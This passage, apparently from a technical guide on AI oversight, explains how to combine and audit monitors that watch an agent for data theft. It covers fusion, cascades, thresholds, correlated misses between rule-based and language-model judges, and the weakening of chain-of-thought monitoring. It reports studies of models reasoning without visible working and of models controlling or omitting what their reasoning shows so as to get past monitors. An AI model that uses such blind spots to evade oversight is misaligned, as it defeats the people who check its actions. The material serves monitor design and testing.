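Itkin (2026), in *Temporal Multi-Signal Fusion for Token-Level Hallucination Detection*, tested a detector that judged each word of an answer using 33 features, such as whether the word appeared in the source and how unlikely it was according to a small language model. Adding hidden states, the activations passed between a model's layers, lowered the detector's AUROC from 0.770 to 0.748 on answers by a Llama model and from 0.833 to 0.793 on answers by a Mistral model.

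Liu and colleagues trained a classifier on each of the 15 possible combinations of four internal signals: hidden states, token probabilities, attention and the contributions of individual layers. The best single classifier used three signals, and adding the fourth didn't help. Their final detector combined the scores and internal representations of three classifiers, which together used all four signals.

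The table compares each combination with the better of its two monitors. The last two rows are for Natural Questions, a set of questions that Liu and colleagues kept out of training. These questions were answered without retrieved documents.

| Combination | AUROC, better part alone | AUROC, combined |
|---|---:|---:|
| Rathmayr and colleagues: text detector and probe | 0.894 | 0.924 |
| Jasiński and colleagues: text and internal detectors | 0.878 | 0.900 |
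| Itkin: text and attention features | 0.838 | 0.866 |
| Itkin: text features and hidden states, Llama | 0.770 | 0.748 |
| Itkin: text features and hidden states, Mistral | 0.833 | 0.793 |
| Liu and colleagues: four single-signal classifiers | 0.795 | 0.785 |
| Liu and colleagues: three selected classifiers | 0.795 | 0.814 |

Adding a channel helped most when the channel was accurate on its own. In Itkin's study, hidden states alone had an AUROC of only about 0.63, while attention features from another model reached 0.838. The hidden states also added 16,384 numbers for each word, about 500 times as many as the original features. Itkin fed all these numbers into one classifier, which gave it many more chances to fit noise. A combiner that received a single score from the hidden states could have given that score a weight near zero.

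Rathmayr and colleagues used the same collection of answers as Itkin, but activations were their better channel. Their task was easier because they judged whole answers and could average the activations over all the words. They also limited what the probe could learn by reducing thousands of activation values to 512 combinations. Without that step or stronger regularisation, the probe's AUROC fell to between 0.786 and 0.851, depending on the model it read. A company that finds activations useless in a blend should therefore check whether the probe is overfitting before discarding them.

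Liu and colleagues found that combining classifiers can fail to improve detection even when the classifiers are accurate and make different errors. The classifiers using weaker signals were right on between a third and a half of the cases that the hidden-state classifier got wrong. But when the model answered without documents, combining four single-signal classifiers gave a lower AUROC than using hidden states alone on all three sets of held-out questions. The combiner has no way to determine in advance which classifier is right, and the patterns it learned for when to rely on each one may not have carried over to new questions. Results were better when some classifiers took several signals as input together.

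No rule for combining scores can recover cases in which every monitor's score looks harmless. Jasiński and colleagues also tested a language model as a third detector. All three detectors caught the same 39% of the hallucinations and missed the same 12%, nearly three times the share expected if their misses were independent. Almost all of the hallucinations that all three missed were single short words such as "was" or "The", which can't be distinguished from correct words without the audio.

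### Passing uncertain cases to a costlier monitor

Averaging requires the company to apply every monitor to every run. A cascade avoids this by applying a cheap monitor first and setting two thresholds on its score. The system passes runs that score below the lower threshold, flags those that score above the upper one, and sends the rest to a more expensive monitor, whose result is final.

Kramár and colleagues describe Google DeepMind's cascade for Gemini, in which a probe checks for requests to help with cyberattacks and Gemini 2.5 Flash judges the requests for which the probe's result is uncertain. The cascade monitors users' prompts, not an agent's actions.

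The probe passes each token's activations from the middle of the model through a small neural network. It then computes a weighted average over each window of 10 tokens and uses the highest average as its score. This keeps the harmless text in a long prompt from diluting the score of a short, harmful request. A linear probe that averaged over the whole prompt missed 99% of the attacks hidden in long prompts, while the windowed probe missed 3%, although it was trained only on short prompts.

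The researchers chose the thresholds to minimise a weighted error in which a false alarm on ordinary traffic counted ten times as much as a missed attack. This error was 2.64% on the test data for the probe alone and 2.04% for Flash alone. The cascade, which sent 8% of cases to Flash, had a lower error than either. The confidence intervals are wide and overlap, so the evidence that the cascade has a lower error than Flash is weaker than the evidence that it saves money. An appendix gives the share of cases sent to Flash as about 3%, which fits the reported cost of one-fiftieth better than 8% does, unless the prompts sent to Flash were shorter than average.

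A cascade can be more accurate than its stronger monitor because the two monitors make different errors. The probe missed 2.4% of known jailbreaks, while Flash missed 8.7%. On attacks spread over several turns of conversation, however, the probe missed 26% and Flash missed 14%. Past a certain point, sending more cases to Flash increased the error because Flash overruled the probe on cases where the probe was more reliable.

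For the company, the calculation might look like this:

| Probe score | Bad runs (of 100) | Harmless runs (of 100,000) | What happens |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Above the upper threshold | 50 | 100 | The system flags them all |
| Between the thresholds | 40 | 8,000 | The language model flags 32 bad and 160 harmless runs |
| Below the lower threshold | 10 | 91,900 | The system passes them all |

The cascade catches 82% of thefts at a false positive rate of 0.26%. A better language model could catch at most 8 more, because it never reads the 10 runs with the lowest scores. If a theft leaves evidence only in the log and the first monitor reads only activations, the cascade neglects the log however well the second monitor would have used it. The company can estimate this loss by sending a random sample of low-scoring runs to the second monitor as well. (The extract-then-judge method described earlier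 has a similar weakness.)

Rathmayr and colleagues found that this kind of routing did worse than averaging. When they sent only the answers the text detector was uncertain about to the probe, and replaced the text detector's score with the probe's, the AUROC rose by 0.019 to 0.029 over the text detector, compared with 0.051 to 0.060 for averaging. The best achievable F1 score fell by 0.026 to 0.042. The answers the text detector had settled kept scores close to zero, while the others had probe scores spread over the middle of the range, so no single threshold suited both groups. The Gemini cascade avoids this problem because Flash returns a verdict instead of a score. A company that can afford to run both monitors on every answer should test averaging first.

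### What counts as one alarm

The false positive rates so far apply to monitors that give one score per run. A monitor that scores every tool call has many chances to raise a false alarm during one task. Gao calculates the resulting false positive rate per task when the monitor flags 5% of harmless steps and its errors are independent. The last column gives the false positive rate per step that would keep the rate per task at 5%.

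| Steps per task | Harmless tasks with a false alarm | Rate per step for 5% per task |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| 5 | 22.6% | 1.0% |
| 10 | 40.1% | 0.5% |
| 20 | 64.2% | 0.3% |

Errors within a task are rarely independent. For ten steps, the false positive rate per task could be anywhere from 5% to 50%, so the company has to measure it on whole tasks. Using several monitors creates more chances for a false positive. If all the errors were independent, four monitors that each score 20 steps, with a false positive rate of 0.1% per step, would flag 7.7% of harmless tasks.

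Gao's audit of activation monitors included AgentDojo, the test in which an agent reads an attacker's instruction. The agent attempted each case ten times. A monitor that averaged the activations over the agent's input separated individual safe attempts from unsafe ones with an AUROC of 0.922. But a false alarm on any safe attempt counted as a false positive for the whole case, so the threshold had to be above the highest of up to ten safe scores in nearly every case. At the threshold for a 5% false positive rate, the monitor caught none of the 38 cases with an unsafe attempt. At the threshold for a 10% rate, it caught 4.

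The ten attempts are a stress test for systems that retry a task. A company whose agent attempts each task only once would need a different threshold and might catch more. The ranking of monitors can change depending on whether an alarm applies to a step, an attempt or a task, so the company should decide this before comparing them.

Choosing by AUROC can also select the wrong monitor when the unit stays the same. In an exploratory test on predicting refusals, Gao retrained a monitor to do well at false positive rates up to 10%. Its AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but its catch rate at the 10% threshold rose from 77.8% to 81.1%, with fewer false alarms. A similar attempt for the 5% threshold lowered the catch rate from 71.9% to 57.4%.

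### Whether the threshold has enough data behind it

As noted earlier, setting any threshold requires at least 59 independent harmless tasks for a 5% false positive rate and 299 for 1%. With few tasks, the threshold also has to be higher to allow for chance. For a 5% rate, Gao's method places the threshold at the second-highest score among 100 harmless tasks and at the twelfth-highest among 372.

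Combining monitors can increase the amount of data needed. If the company uses the either-monitor rule and sets each threshold separately for a 0.5% rate, it needs at least 598 harmless tasks for each, at the same level of confidence. It can avoid this by reducing the rule to a single score:

1. Use one set of harmless tasks to put the monitors' scores on a common scale.
2. For each new task, take the highest score that any monitor gives to any step.
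3. Set one threshold on that number, using at least 299 other harmless tasks.

The same procedure works for an average or a learned combiner, as long as the company fixes the formula before it sets the threshold. The guarantee then covers the whole system, whether or not the monitors' false alarms are independent.

The guarantee holds only while new tasks resemble the ones used to set the threshold. In AgentDojo, Gao set thresholds that should have kept the false positive rate below 10%, but the monitors flagged between 18.7% and 20.0% of the harmless test cases. Chance alone would produce this many false alarms from the activation monitor less than 0.2% of the time, so the test cases probably differed from those used to set the thresholds.

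An average over all tasks can also hide a problem in one type of work. At the 5% threshold, the text monitor flagged 2.7% of harmless cases overall but 14.3% of those involving Slack, a workplace messaging service. All the attacks the monitors caught at that threshold were also in the Slack cases. The company should therefore count false alarms separately for each type of task and reset the threshold when the agent's work changes.

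## Measuring whether monitors miss the same cases

The example in the previous section uses invented catch rates and assumes that the two monitors err independently. If they tend to miss the same thefts, the second monitor protects the company much less than its own catch rate suggests. To find out whether they do, the company has to measure the joint miss rate, the share of thefts that both monitors miss.

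### When miss rates multiply

If two monitors each miss 20% of bad runs and their misses are independent, both will miss the same run 4% of the time. But misses can be correlated even when neither monitor influences the other. Suppose 80% of bad runs are easy, and each monitor misses 5% of them. The other 20% are hard, and each monitor misses 80% of those. Each monitor's overall miss rate is still 20%. If misses are independent within each group, both monitors miss 0.25% of the easy runs and 64% of the hard ones. The joint miss rate is then 0.8 × 0.25% + 0.2 × 64%, or 13%, more than three times the 4% expected if misses were independent across all bad runs.

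Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, gives the general formula for two checks that are independent on any single case:

joint miss rate = (miss rate of A × miss rate of B) + covariance

The covariance measures how much the two monitors' chances of missing a run rise and fall together across runs. Here it is 9 percentage points, and adding it to the 4% gives 13%. Ghanem credits the software researchers Eckhardt and Lee with showing that the covariance is positive whenever the same cases are hard for everyone.

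The correlation between two monitors' misses can also be negative. Suppose monitor A misses 35% of thefts by upload and 5% of thefts by email, monitor B misses 5% of thefts by upload and 35% of thefts by email, and the two kinds of theft are equally common. Each monitor still misses 20% overall. If their misses are independent within each kind of theft, both monitors miss 0.35 × 0.05, or 1.75%, of thefts, which is less than half the 4% expected if their misses were independent overall. Littlewood and Miller showed that deliberately using different methods can have this effect in software.

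### Programs that failed together

Software engineers faced this problem decades before AI monitors existed. In N-version programming, several teams write a program to the same specification, and a computer runs all the versions and uses the majority answer. The method's expected reliability depends on the versions failing independently. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, by Knight and Leveson (1986), tested that assumption with 27 programs written by students at two universities. Each program had to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile, and had to pass 200 test cases to enter the experiment.

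In a million further test cases, 23 of the 27 programs were right more than 99.9% of the time, and six of those never failed. But several programs failed on the same test case far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent, and in some cases eight failed at once. The students had been told not to discuss the work with one another, but when Knight and Leveson asked which parts of the problem had been hardest, the students gave very similar answers.

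Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, using 48 programs written by AI agents with various models and in three programming languages. At least two programs failed together in 429 of a million test cases, compared with about 115 expected if the programs had failed independently. They traced many of these failures to hard or ambiguous parts of the specification.

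Voting still reduced failures, from an average of 387 test cases for a single program to 131 for a vote among three. More than two thirds of the possible groups of three never failed. But if the programs had failed independently, the average vote would have failed less than once in the million cases, so multiplying their failure rates would have greatly overstated the benefit of voting.

Reliability engineers use the beta factor, β, to account for failures with a common cause, such as vibration or bad maintenance. As ReliaSoft's *The Beta Factor Method* explains, β is the share of a component's failure rate that comes from a cause common to several components. If each of two components fails with probability p, the probability that both fail is about βp + ((1 − β)p)². With p at 1% and β at 10%, this is 0.108%, about 11 times the 0.01% expected if the failures were independent. Almost all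 of that probability comes from the common cause, so making the components more reliable in other ways would hardly reduce it.

The nuclear industry led this work. *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, by Rausand and Lundteigen, dates the industry's first guideline to 1975. *An Application of a Modified Beta Factor Method*, by Shorthill, Bao and colleagues (2022), adapts the method to software in digital control systems.

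### One rule layer and four judges

Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured how often monitors that check an agent's action before it runs miss the same cases. The test set contained 1,119 actions from three collections, with 560 labelled "block", 379 "allow" and 180 "warn". Yang measured misses on the 560 labelled "block".

One monitor was a set of 174 rules, each a text pattern that a program looks for in the action. The other four were language models acting as judges: GPT-5.5, Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5. An older version, Opus 4.8, answered in place of Opus 5 in 50 of 112 batches, and in 36 of those 50 only a field in the call records showed the substitution. All five monitors read the text of the action, and none saw the agent's reasoning, system log or activations, so the study compares different ways of reading one channel.

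The table shows two of the pairs.

| | Rules and Opus | Haiku and Opus |
|---|---:|---:|
| Separate miss rates | 13.4% and 10.5% | 10.5% and 10.5% |
| Joint miss rate if independent | 1.4% | 1.1% |
| Joint miss rate observed | 1.3% | 5.2% |
| Actions both missed, of 560 | 7 | 29 |
| Phi coefficient | −0.02 | 0.43 |
| Effective number of layers | 2.06 | 1.32 |

For the first pair, multiplying the miss rates gives 0.134 × 0.105 = 0.014, or about 8 of the 560 actions, which is close to the 7 that both monitors missed. For the two judges, it gives 0.105 × 0.105 = 0.011, or about 6 actions, but both judges missed 29. A company that already used Opus and chose its second monitor by accuracy would pick Haiku over the rules and let through about four times as many dangerous actions.

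### The phi coefficient and the effective number of layers

The phi coefficient is the ordinary correlation between two yes-or-no records, here whether each monitor missed each bad action. If the monitors' miss rates are p1 and p2 and their joint miss rate is P, then

phi = (P − p1·p2) / √(p1(1 − p1)·p2(1 − p2))

For Haiku and Opus, the numerator is 0.0518 − 0.0111 = 0.0407 and the denominator is 0.0943, so phi is 0.43. A phi of zero means no correlation, and a negative value means the monitors miss the same cases less often than independence would predict. In Yang's four pairs that each combined rules with a judge, phi ranged from −0.04 to 0.04. In the six pairs of judges, it ranged from 0.15 to 0.60, and all six correlations were statistically significant.

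A low phi can be misleading when the monitors' miss rates are far apart. If one monitor misses 1% of bad runs and the other misses 50%, phi can't exceed about 0.10, even if the weaker monitor misses every run that the stronger one does. The company should also divide phi by its maximum. If p1 and p2 are the two miss rates and p1 is no larger than p2, the maximum is √(p1(1 − p2) / (p2(1 − p1))).

Yang's other measure turns the joint miss rate into a number of layers. If n independent monitors each miss a share g of bad cases, all of them miss a share gⁿ. Solving for n gives

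effective number of layers = ln(joint miss rate) / ln(g)

where g is the geometric mean of the miss rates, which for two monitors is the square root of their product. For the rules and Opus, g is √(0.134 × 0.105), or 0.119, and the result is ln(0.0125)/ln(0.119), or 2.06. For the two judges, g is 0.105, and ln(0.0518)/ln(0.105) is 1.32. Adding a second judge was therefore worth about a third of an independent layer.

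When the second monitor adds nothing, this measure equals 1 only if the two miss rates are equal. In the example with miss rates of 1% and 50%, the joint miss rate can't exceed 1%, because the better monitor misses only 1%. If the weaker monitor catches nothing that the stronger one misses, the measure is ln(0.01)/ln(0.0707), or 1.74. Yang calls this lowest possible value the floor and reports it beside every result. The floor is 1.06 for the rules and Opus and 1.00 for the two judges, so neither result in the table is an artefact of unequal miss rates.

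The effective number of layers also doesn't measure how good the monitors are. Two independent monitors that each miss half of all thefts count as two full layers, even though a quarter of the thefts get past both.

### Is "send to a human" a catch?

The monitors could also answer "review", which sends the action to a person. The figures so far count that answer as a catch. GPT-5.5 gave it for 47 of the 560 dangerous actions, and the other monitors each gave it for between 2 and 17. Counting "review" as a miss raises GPT-5.5's miss rate from 1.4% to 9.8%.

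Counting referrals as catches rather than misses reversed five of Yang's conclusions, each time in GPT-5.5's favour. GPT-5.5 then looked like by far the most accurate judge and the least correlated with the others. It also seemed to catch 21 actions that all three Claude judges had missed, but 8 of those were referrals. With referrals counted as misses, its accuracy was ordinary and its correlations with the other judges were at least 0.33.

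Yang had no data on human reviewers, so the study can't show which count is right. The company should count a referral as a catch only if somebody reads it in time and stops the action. The company can't assume this will happen, since human testers missed most of the dangerous commands in the Anthropic study described earlier.

The next table counts referrals as misses.

| Monitors | Actions all missed, of 560 | Floor | Effective layers | 95% interval |
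|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Opus and Sonnet | 53 | 1.15 | 1.22 | 1.09–1.36 |
| Haiku and Opus | 35 | 1.05 | 1.32 | 1.17–1.48 |
| GPT-5.5 and Sonnet | 32 | 1.17 | 1.44 | 1.27–1.63 |
| All four judges | 19 | 1.13 | 1.65 | 1.44–1.90 |
| Rules and Haiku | 14 | 1.01 | 1.86 | 1.60–2.16 |
| Rules and Opus | 7 | 1.06 | 2.09 | 1.75–2.53 |
| Rules and all four judges | 2 | 1.14 | 2.77 | 2.14–3.81 |

Four judges together were worth less than the rules combined with any one judge. Choosing judges from different companies made little difference. Yang added a DeepSeek model on two of the three collections, and pairing it with each of the other four judges was worth 1.26 to 1.34 layers, about the same as pairing two Claude models.

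### A monitor's accuracy doesn't show what it adds

To see what each monitor contributed, Yang took every set of three of the four judges and counted the dangerous actions that the set missed but an added monitor caught. Added up over the four sets, the rules caught 86 and the remaining judge caught 22.

Yang then added rules for cloud services, which lowered the rule layer's own miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%. The total stayed at 86 because, in every set, at least one judge already caught each of the newly caught actions. A crude blocklist of 50 patterns, which missed 85.7% of dangerous actions by itself, still added 9. A developer who improves a monitor should therefore check whether the improvement catches anything the other monitors miss.

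The rules' misses may be less independent of the judges' misses than they appear. In one of the three collections, which covers cloud services and infrastructure, the rules missed 46 of 87 dangerous actions, and no judge missed more than three of those 46. Pooling the collections mixes cases that were hard only for the rules with other cases, which can hide a correlation within each collection.

The odds ratio divides the odds that one monitor misses a case when the other misses it by the odds that it misses a case when the other catches it. A ratio of 1 means the misses are independent. For the rules and Opus, the ratio is 0.86 in the pooled data but 2.18 when Yang compares only cases from the same collection. The 2.18 is too uncertain to distinguish from 1, and a formal test could not establish independence for any of the four pairs.

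Results were also weaker on a set of risky commands from another research team, where every monitor missed most cases. On a scale from 0 at the floor to 1 at full independence, the rules paired with a judge scored between 0.43 and 0.49, while pairs of judges scored between 0.11 and 0.19. Adding the rules to a judge still helped more than adding a second judge, but for both kinds of pair, multiplying the miss rates would have given a badly wrong estimate of how often both monitors missed the same case. None of these tests included anyone trying to get past the monitors.

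### Hard cases or similar monitors?

Two monitors may miss the same theft because it leaves little evidence, or because they have the same weakness. The data rarely show which.

*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) studied seven defences against jailbreaks, including two probes on different layers of the same model. The correlation between failures (phi) could be measured for only 15 of the 21 pairs, because one defence failed too rarely. In the first version of the study, from August 2026, phi was positive in all 15, ranging from 0.30 to 0.75. The two probes' joint miss rate would have been 41% if their misses were independent, but it was 58%.

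The researchers then scored each test case's difficulty by how many of the other defences had failed on it, and looked for correlation among cases with the same score. The pairs of defences that remained correlated varied with the method. In the first analysis, only the two probes were still clearly correlated, which would suggest that most defences fail together because some cases are hard for all of them, while the probes also share a weakness. Three pairs remained correlated when the researchers took the majority of five gradings for each response, and only one pair, not the probes, remained when they set thresholds on different data. They concluded that their data could not identify a shared mechanism.

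In a revised version from November, Alotaibi and Ahmed give another reason for caution. When they repeated the test on the model with no defences, the runs correlated with each other at an average phi of 0.62. The 15 pairs of defences had values from 0.49 to 0.65, so none was distinguishable from that level. Adjusting for how often each case succeeded against the undefended model lowered the pairs' average phi from 0.59 to 0.17. On a second model, case difficulty explained only about a third of the correlation.

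Yang had the same problem with the judges. When the difficulty score came only from the other two judges, difficulty explained 54% of the excess joint misses if referrals counted as catches, and 62% if they counted as misses. When the score also used the rules, those figures fell to 32% and 48%, even though the judges' verdicts on the actions were the same in both calculations.

For example, suppose ten thefts involve a file format that all the language models misread. Every judge misses them, so a difficulty score based on other judges rates them as hard, and the correlation between the judges' misses seems to come from difficulty. The rules catch most of the ten, so including the rules in the score makes these cases look easier, and more of the correlation seems to come from the judges' similarity. Both readings are defensible, because a case can be hard for one kind of monitor and easy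 for another.

The company can measure its joint miss rate without knowing why the monitors miss the same cases, but the remedy depends on the cause. If a person reads the missed runs and finds clear evidence in the log, a different kind of monitor on the same log may catch those runs. If no channel contains clear evidence, adding monitors won't help, and the company needs to record additional information.

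### Anticipating shared failures

Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, argue that AI alignment as a whole may have this problem. Ten techniques that each fail with a probability of 10% would all fail together once in ten billion times if their failures were independent, but 10% of the time if they always failed together. How much safety several techniques provide therefore depends largely on whether the same conditions make them all fail.

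Dung and Mai checked seven alignment techniques against seven conditions that might defeat them, such as sudden jumps in AI capability or a model that pretends during training to accept its developers' goals. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, reinforcement learning from AI feedback, and the use of a weaker model to supervise a stronger one all fit easily into current training methods, and all three are vulnerable to the same five conditions. Six of the seven techniques could fail if models generalise in dangerous ways from their alignment training. They conclude that researchers should often prefer a technique that fails under different conditions, even if it is less reliable on its own.

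Their comparison is based on judgement, not measured failure rates. Two techniques that share a failure condition might still fail on different occasions, so the number of shared conditions doesn't show how correlated their failures are. They also left out monitoring, which they considered a promising addition to the techniques they examined. Yang's rules are a measured example of the same principle. They were less accurate than Opus or Haiku, but adding them to a set of judges improved it more than adding another judge did.

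The company can make a similar list for its monitors before it has any test results. The list might show which monitors would fail if the agent stopped writing down its plans, if the logging service lost data, or if the language model behind several monitors misread a certain kind of script. It should also show which record each monitor reads. Zanolini (2026), in *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors*, found that monitors reading the same record tend to fail together, so the number of independent records matters more than the number of monitors.

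### Bounding the joint miss rate at 1%

Suppose the company wants to show that no more than 1% of bad runs get past all its monitors. It could proceed as follows:

1. Fix each monitor's threshold so that the whole system stays within the intended false positive rate, and decide whether a referral to a person counts as a catch.
2. Collect bad runs that played no part in training the monitors or setting their thresholds.
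3. Run every monitor on every one of these runs, and record each catch and miss.
4. Count the runs that all the monitors miss, and compare the count with the table below.
5. For each pair, compare the joint miss rate with the product of the separate rates, and calculate phi and the effective number of layers, each with its limit.
6. Leave out each monitor in turn and count how many more runs the rest miss.
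7. Read the runs that every monitor missed and look for evidence in each channel.

The company needs to test every monitor on the same runs. Alotaibi and Ahmed tested six defences separately and found that all six failed on 47% of cases. When they tested the six as one system, it failed on 57%. If the company averages the monitors' scores, it should also count the combined system's misses, because an average can catch a run in which no single score reaches its own threshold.

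The number of runs needed depends on how many joint misses the company will accept. In each row of the table, a system with a true joint miss rate of 1% or more would pass at most 5% of the time. The last three columns give the chance that a system with a lower rate passes.

| Bad runs | Joint misses allowed | Passes if true rate is 0.1% | Passes if true rate is 0.25% | Passes if true rate is 0.5% |
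|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 299 | 0 | 74% | 47% | 22% |
| 473 | 1 | 92% | 67% | 32% |
| 628 | 2 | 97% | 79% | 39% |
| 773 | 3 | 99% | 87% | 46% |

The minimum is 299 runs, the same as for a 1% false positive rate. But with 299 runs, a system whose joint-miss rate is half the target would fail the test more than three quarters of the time. The company has to choose the row before it sees the results, because starting with 299 runs and adding more only after finding a joint miss would give a bad system several chances to pass.

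Yang's 560 dangerous actions would not have been enough to determine whether the rules and Opus tend to miss the same cases. Both missed 7 of the actions, or 1.25%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.5% to 2.6%.

As with harmless tasks, the runs have to be independent, so 30 near-identical thefts from one script count for little more than one. The mix of cases also matters, because adding easy thefts lowers the joint miss rate without making the monitors any better. To show that the rate is below 1% for each type of incident, the company needs at least 299 runs of each type. With 100 bad runs and no joint misses, it can show only that the rate is below 3%.

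## Testing again when the favoured channel weakens

A monitor that neglects the system log can keep passing its tests as long as the agent writes down its plans. Suppose the audited monitor catches 90% of the thefts that the agent's reasoning reveals and 35% of the others. Another monitor, trained with the remedies described earlier, also catches 90% of the revealed thefts but catches 70% of the others. Each monitor's overall catch rate is the average of its two rates, weighted by how common each kind of theft is.

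| Thefts with revealing reasoning | Monitor that neglects the log | Better-trained monitor |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 95% | 87.3% | 89.0% |
| 70% | 73.5% | 84.0% |
| 50% | 62.5% | 80.0% |

In the top row, the monitors are less than 2 points apart, and the company would probably treat them as equally good. Even if the better one caught every theft the other caught, the company would need about 340 bad runs to expect six extra catches, the fewest that would be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. It could find the difference much sooner by testing both monitors on 60 thefts that the reasoning doesn't reveal. They would catch about 21 and 42 of these.

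If the share of thefts with revealing reasoning falls to 70%, the miss rate of the monitor that neglects the log rises from 12.8% to 26.5%, even though the monitor has not changed. The company could easily fail to notice. Its stored test runs contain reasoning from the old version of the agent, so the monitor still catches 87.3% of those. In live use, the company sees alarms but not misses. Alarms would fall from 87 to about 74 per 100 thefts, which could look like better behaviour by the agent.

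Revealing reasoning is also more common among caught thefts than among all thefts. When the true share is 70%, the monitor catches 63 thefts with revealing reasoning and 10.5 without it of every 100 thefts, so the share among caught thefts is 86%. The company can correct the share by dividing each count by its catch rate, which gives 63/0.90 = 70 and 10.5/0.35 = 30. This works only if both catch rates still hold and the company has caught enough thefts for the counts to be reliable.

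### Models that need to write less

An agent's reasoning may stop revealing a theft because the model no longer needs to write out its plan, or because it can leave the plan out of what it writes. AISI has tracked both abilities in its pre-release tests of models. In December 2026, Taylor and colleagues reported that many of the properties that make agents monitorable are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

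AISI tested how much models can do without writing by giving them maths problems to solve with no written working. It rated each problem by how long a strong competition student would need. GPT-6 Astra solved problems rated at about 40 minutes, while previously tested models reached only about 6 minutes, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings. Both times are estimates of difficulty, and the test covers only mathematics. Copying a database to an outside server may take less thought than a six-minute problem, so the increase matters most for elaborate plans that earlier models would have had to write out.

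*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* gives a similar result on a wider set of tasks. It estimates that the model, without a chain of thought, completes tasks of between 8 minutes and an hour half the time, with the true length probably 15 to 40 minutes. The range is wide because the model solved nearly all the tasks. The researchers' earlier median forecast, based on data up to April 2026, was that models could pass 7 minutes by 2028.

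Models' ability to do without written reasoning seems to improve with ordinary progress in training. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) examined the effects of pretraining, architecture, reinforcement learning and model-generated training data. Among models working without written reasoning, those whose base models had lower perplexity did better. A base model is a model after pretraining alone, and perplexity measures how badly it predicts text. A perplexity of 4 means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it had to choose among four equally likely tokens. Developers try to lower perplexity with every new base model, so they may unintentionally weaken the chain of thought as a channel for monitoring.

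Some changes in architecture had the same effect. draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, gives the example of looped transformers, which run text through the same layers several times, doing more computation before writing each token. GPT-6 Astra reportedly has this design. draganover also collects evidence for the link with perplexity and asks all leading developers to publish their figures. A company that buys its model from one of them could then get some warning before it switches to a new version.

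### Control over what the reasoning shows

In March 2026, models had little control over their written reasoning. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* tested 13 models on more than 13,000 tasks. Each task combined an ordinary benchmark problem with an instruction about the reasoning, such as avoiding certain keywords or using only lowercase letters. The models followed the instruction in 0.1% to 15.4% of cases. They often noted in their reasoning that they were failing to comply, but kept failing. Telling them that a monitor was reading their reasoning raised compliance only slightly.

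Models had less control over their chains of thought when they reasoned for longer. *Reasoning Models Struggle to Control Their Chains of Thought*, a summary of the same study, adds that control was also weaker on harder tasks and when the model needed the reasoning to reach the right answer. A monitor has the most to gain from reading the chain of thought in these cases.

At matched reasoning lengths, control scores rose from 16.1% in GPT-5.6 Sol to 60.9% in GPT-6 Astra, according to the news site Forkast. AISI found that recent models were better than earlier ones at leaving out specified content, though they still struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. They have also become better at getting past monitors in tests.

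OpenAI's two studies differ on how reinforcement learning affects a model's control over its reasoning. In the March study, a 7-billion-parameter model's control fell by more than a factor of ten as it trained on mathematics. In the November study, OpenAI found that reinforcement learning and model-generated data can both increase control. The findings may be compatible, because the March result came from one small model and one kind of task. But a developer can't assume that more reinforcement learning will make the reasoning harder to control.

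All these tests measure what a model can do when instructed to, which may differ from what it does on its own. AISI gave no figures for how often models leave things out in ordinary use. OpenAI calls both abilities imperfect proxies for monitorability, and *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) describes it as an open question whether models with more control are harder to monitor.

Developers may also be able to reverse some of the decline. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) used extra training to make the chain of thought retain as much information as possible about the output. This largely restored monitorability in models that the researchers had deliberately made harder to monitor. In ordinary models, it improved predictions of safety-related behaviour, both by monitors that read the reasoning and by activation probes. The share of thefts with revealing reasoning could therefore rise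 or fall with a new version. The published studies don't give that share for any company's agent, so the company has to measure it for its own.

### What should trigger a new audit

| Change | What it can affect | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| New version of the watched model, including a fine-tuned one | How much the reasoning reveals, and how the activations encode it | The full audit, on new bad runs, after retraining any probes |
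| New reasoning settings, or summaries in place of raw reasoning | The content of the chain of thought | The reasoning-only baseline and the tests with reasoning removed |
| New monitor, prompt or fusion module | Which channels the monitor uses | Every blanking and swap test |
| Changed log format | Whether the monitor can read the log | A comparison of both formats on the same runs |
| New tools or types of task | What harmless runs look like | The threshold and each channel's gain |

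Fine-tuning belongs in the table because even a small amount can change how a model uses its reasoning. In April, METR (2026) fine-tuned models to follow instructions about their reasoning, then tested them on OpenAI's set of instructions. The models' control over their reasoning rose by 5.9% on average, or by 5.0% excluding an instruction type that closely resembled one used in training. METR didn't know whether the effect would carry over to agents.

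The company should produce new bad runs by giving a new version of the watched model the tasks that led to the earlier bad runs. If the new version behaves well on them, the company can instruct it to steal, as long as the monitor can't see the instruction. An instructed agent may describe its plans more openly than one that steals unprompted, so the share of instructed runs whose reasoning reveals the theft is probably an upper limit on the share for unprompted thefts.

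In practice, reasoning can be counted as revealing a theft if the reasoning-only monitor flags it at a 1% false positive rate. A person should read some of the runs the monitor misses, because it may fail to detect thefts described in the new model's style. If it flags 70 of 100 thefts, the 95% confidence interval for the share flagged is about 60% to 78%, which is precise enough to rule out the old figure of 95%.

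The company can decide in advance what share would be too low. If it requires an overall catch rate of at least 80%, the monitor that neglects the log fails once the share drops below 82%, since (80 − 35)/(90 − 35) is about 0.82. The better-trained monitor meets the requirement until the share drops below 50%.

A company with no test runs of its own could start with public ones. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) released most of the datasets from OpenAI's comparison of reasoning and actions, with code for scoring monitors. Testing the old and new versions on these datasets would show whether the reasoning has become less informative in general, but not whether it still reveals thefts during backup repairs.

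The company can test a new monitor on stored runs, provided they come from the current version of the agent. If the log format changes, the company can convert the stored logs to the new format and compare the scores run by run. The events are identical, so any change in the scores comes from the format. However, identical scores don't prove that the monitor can read the new logs, because a monitor that neglects the log will score every run the same even if a faulty converter delivers empty logs.

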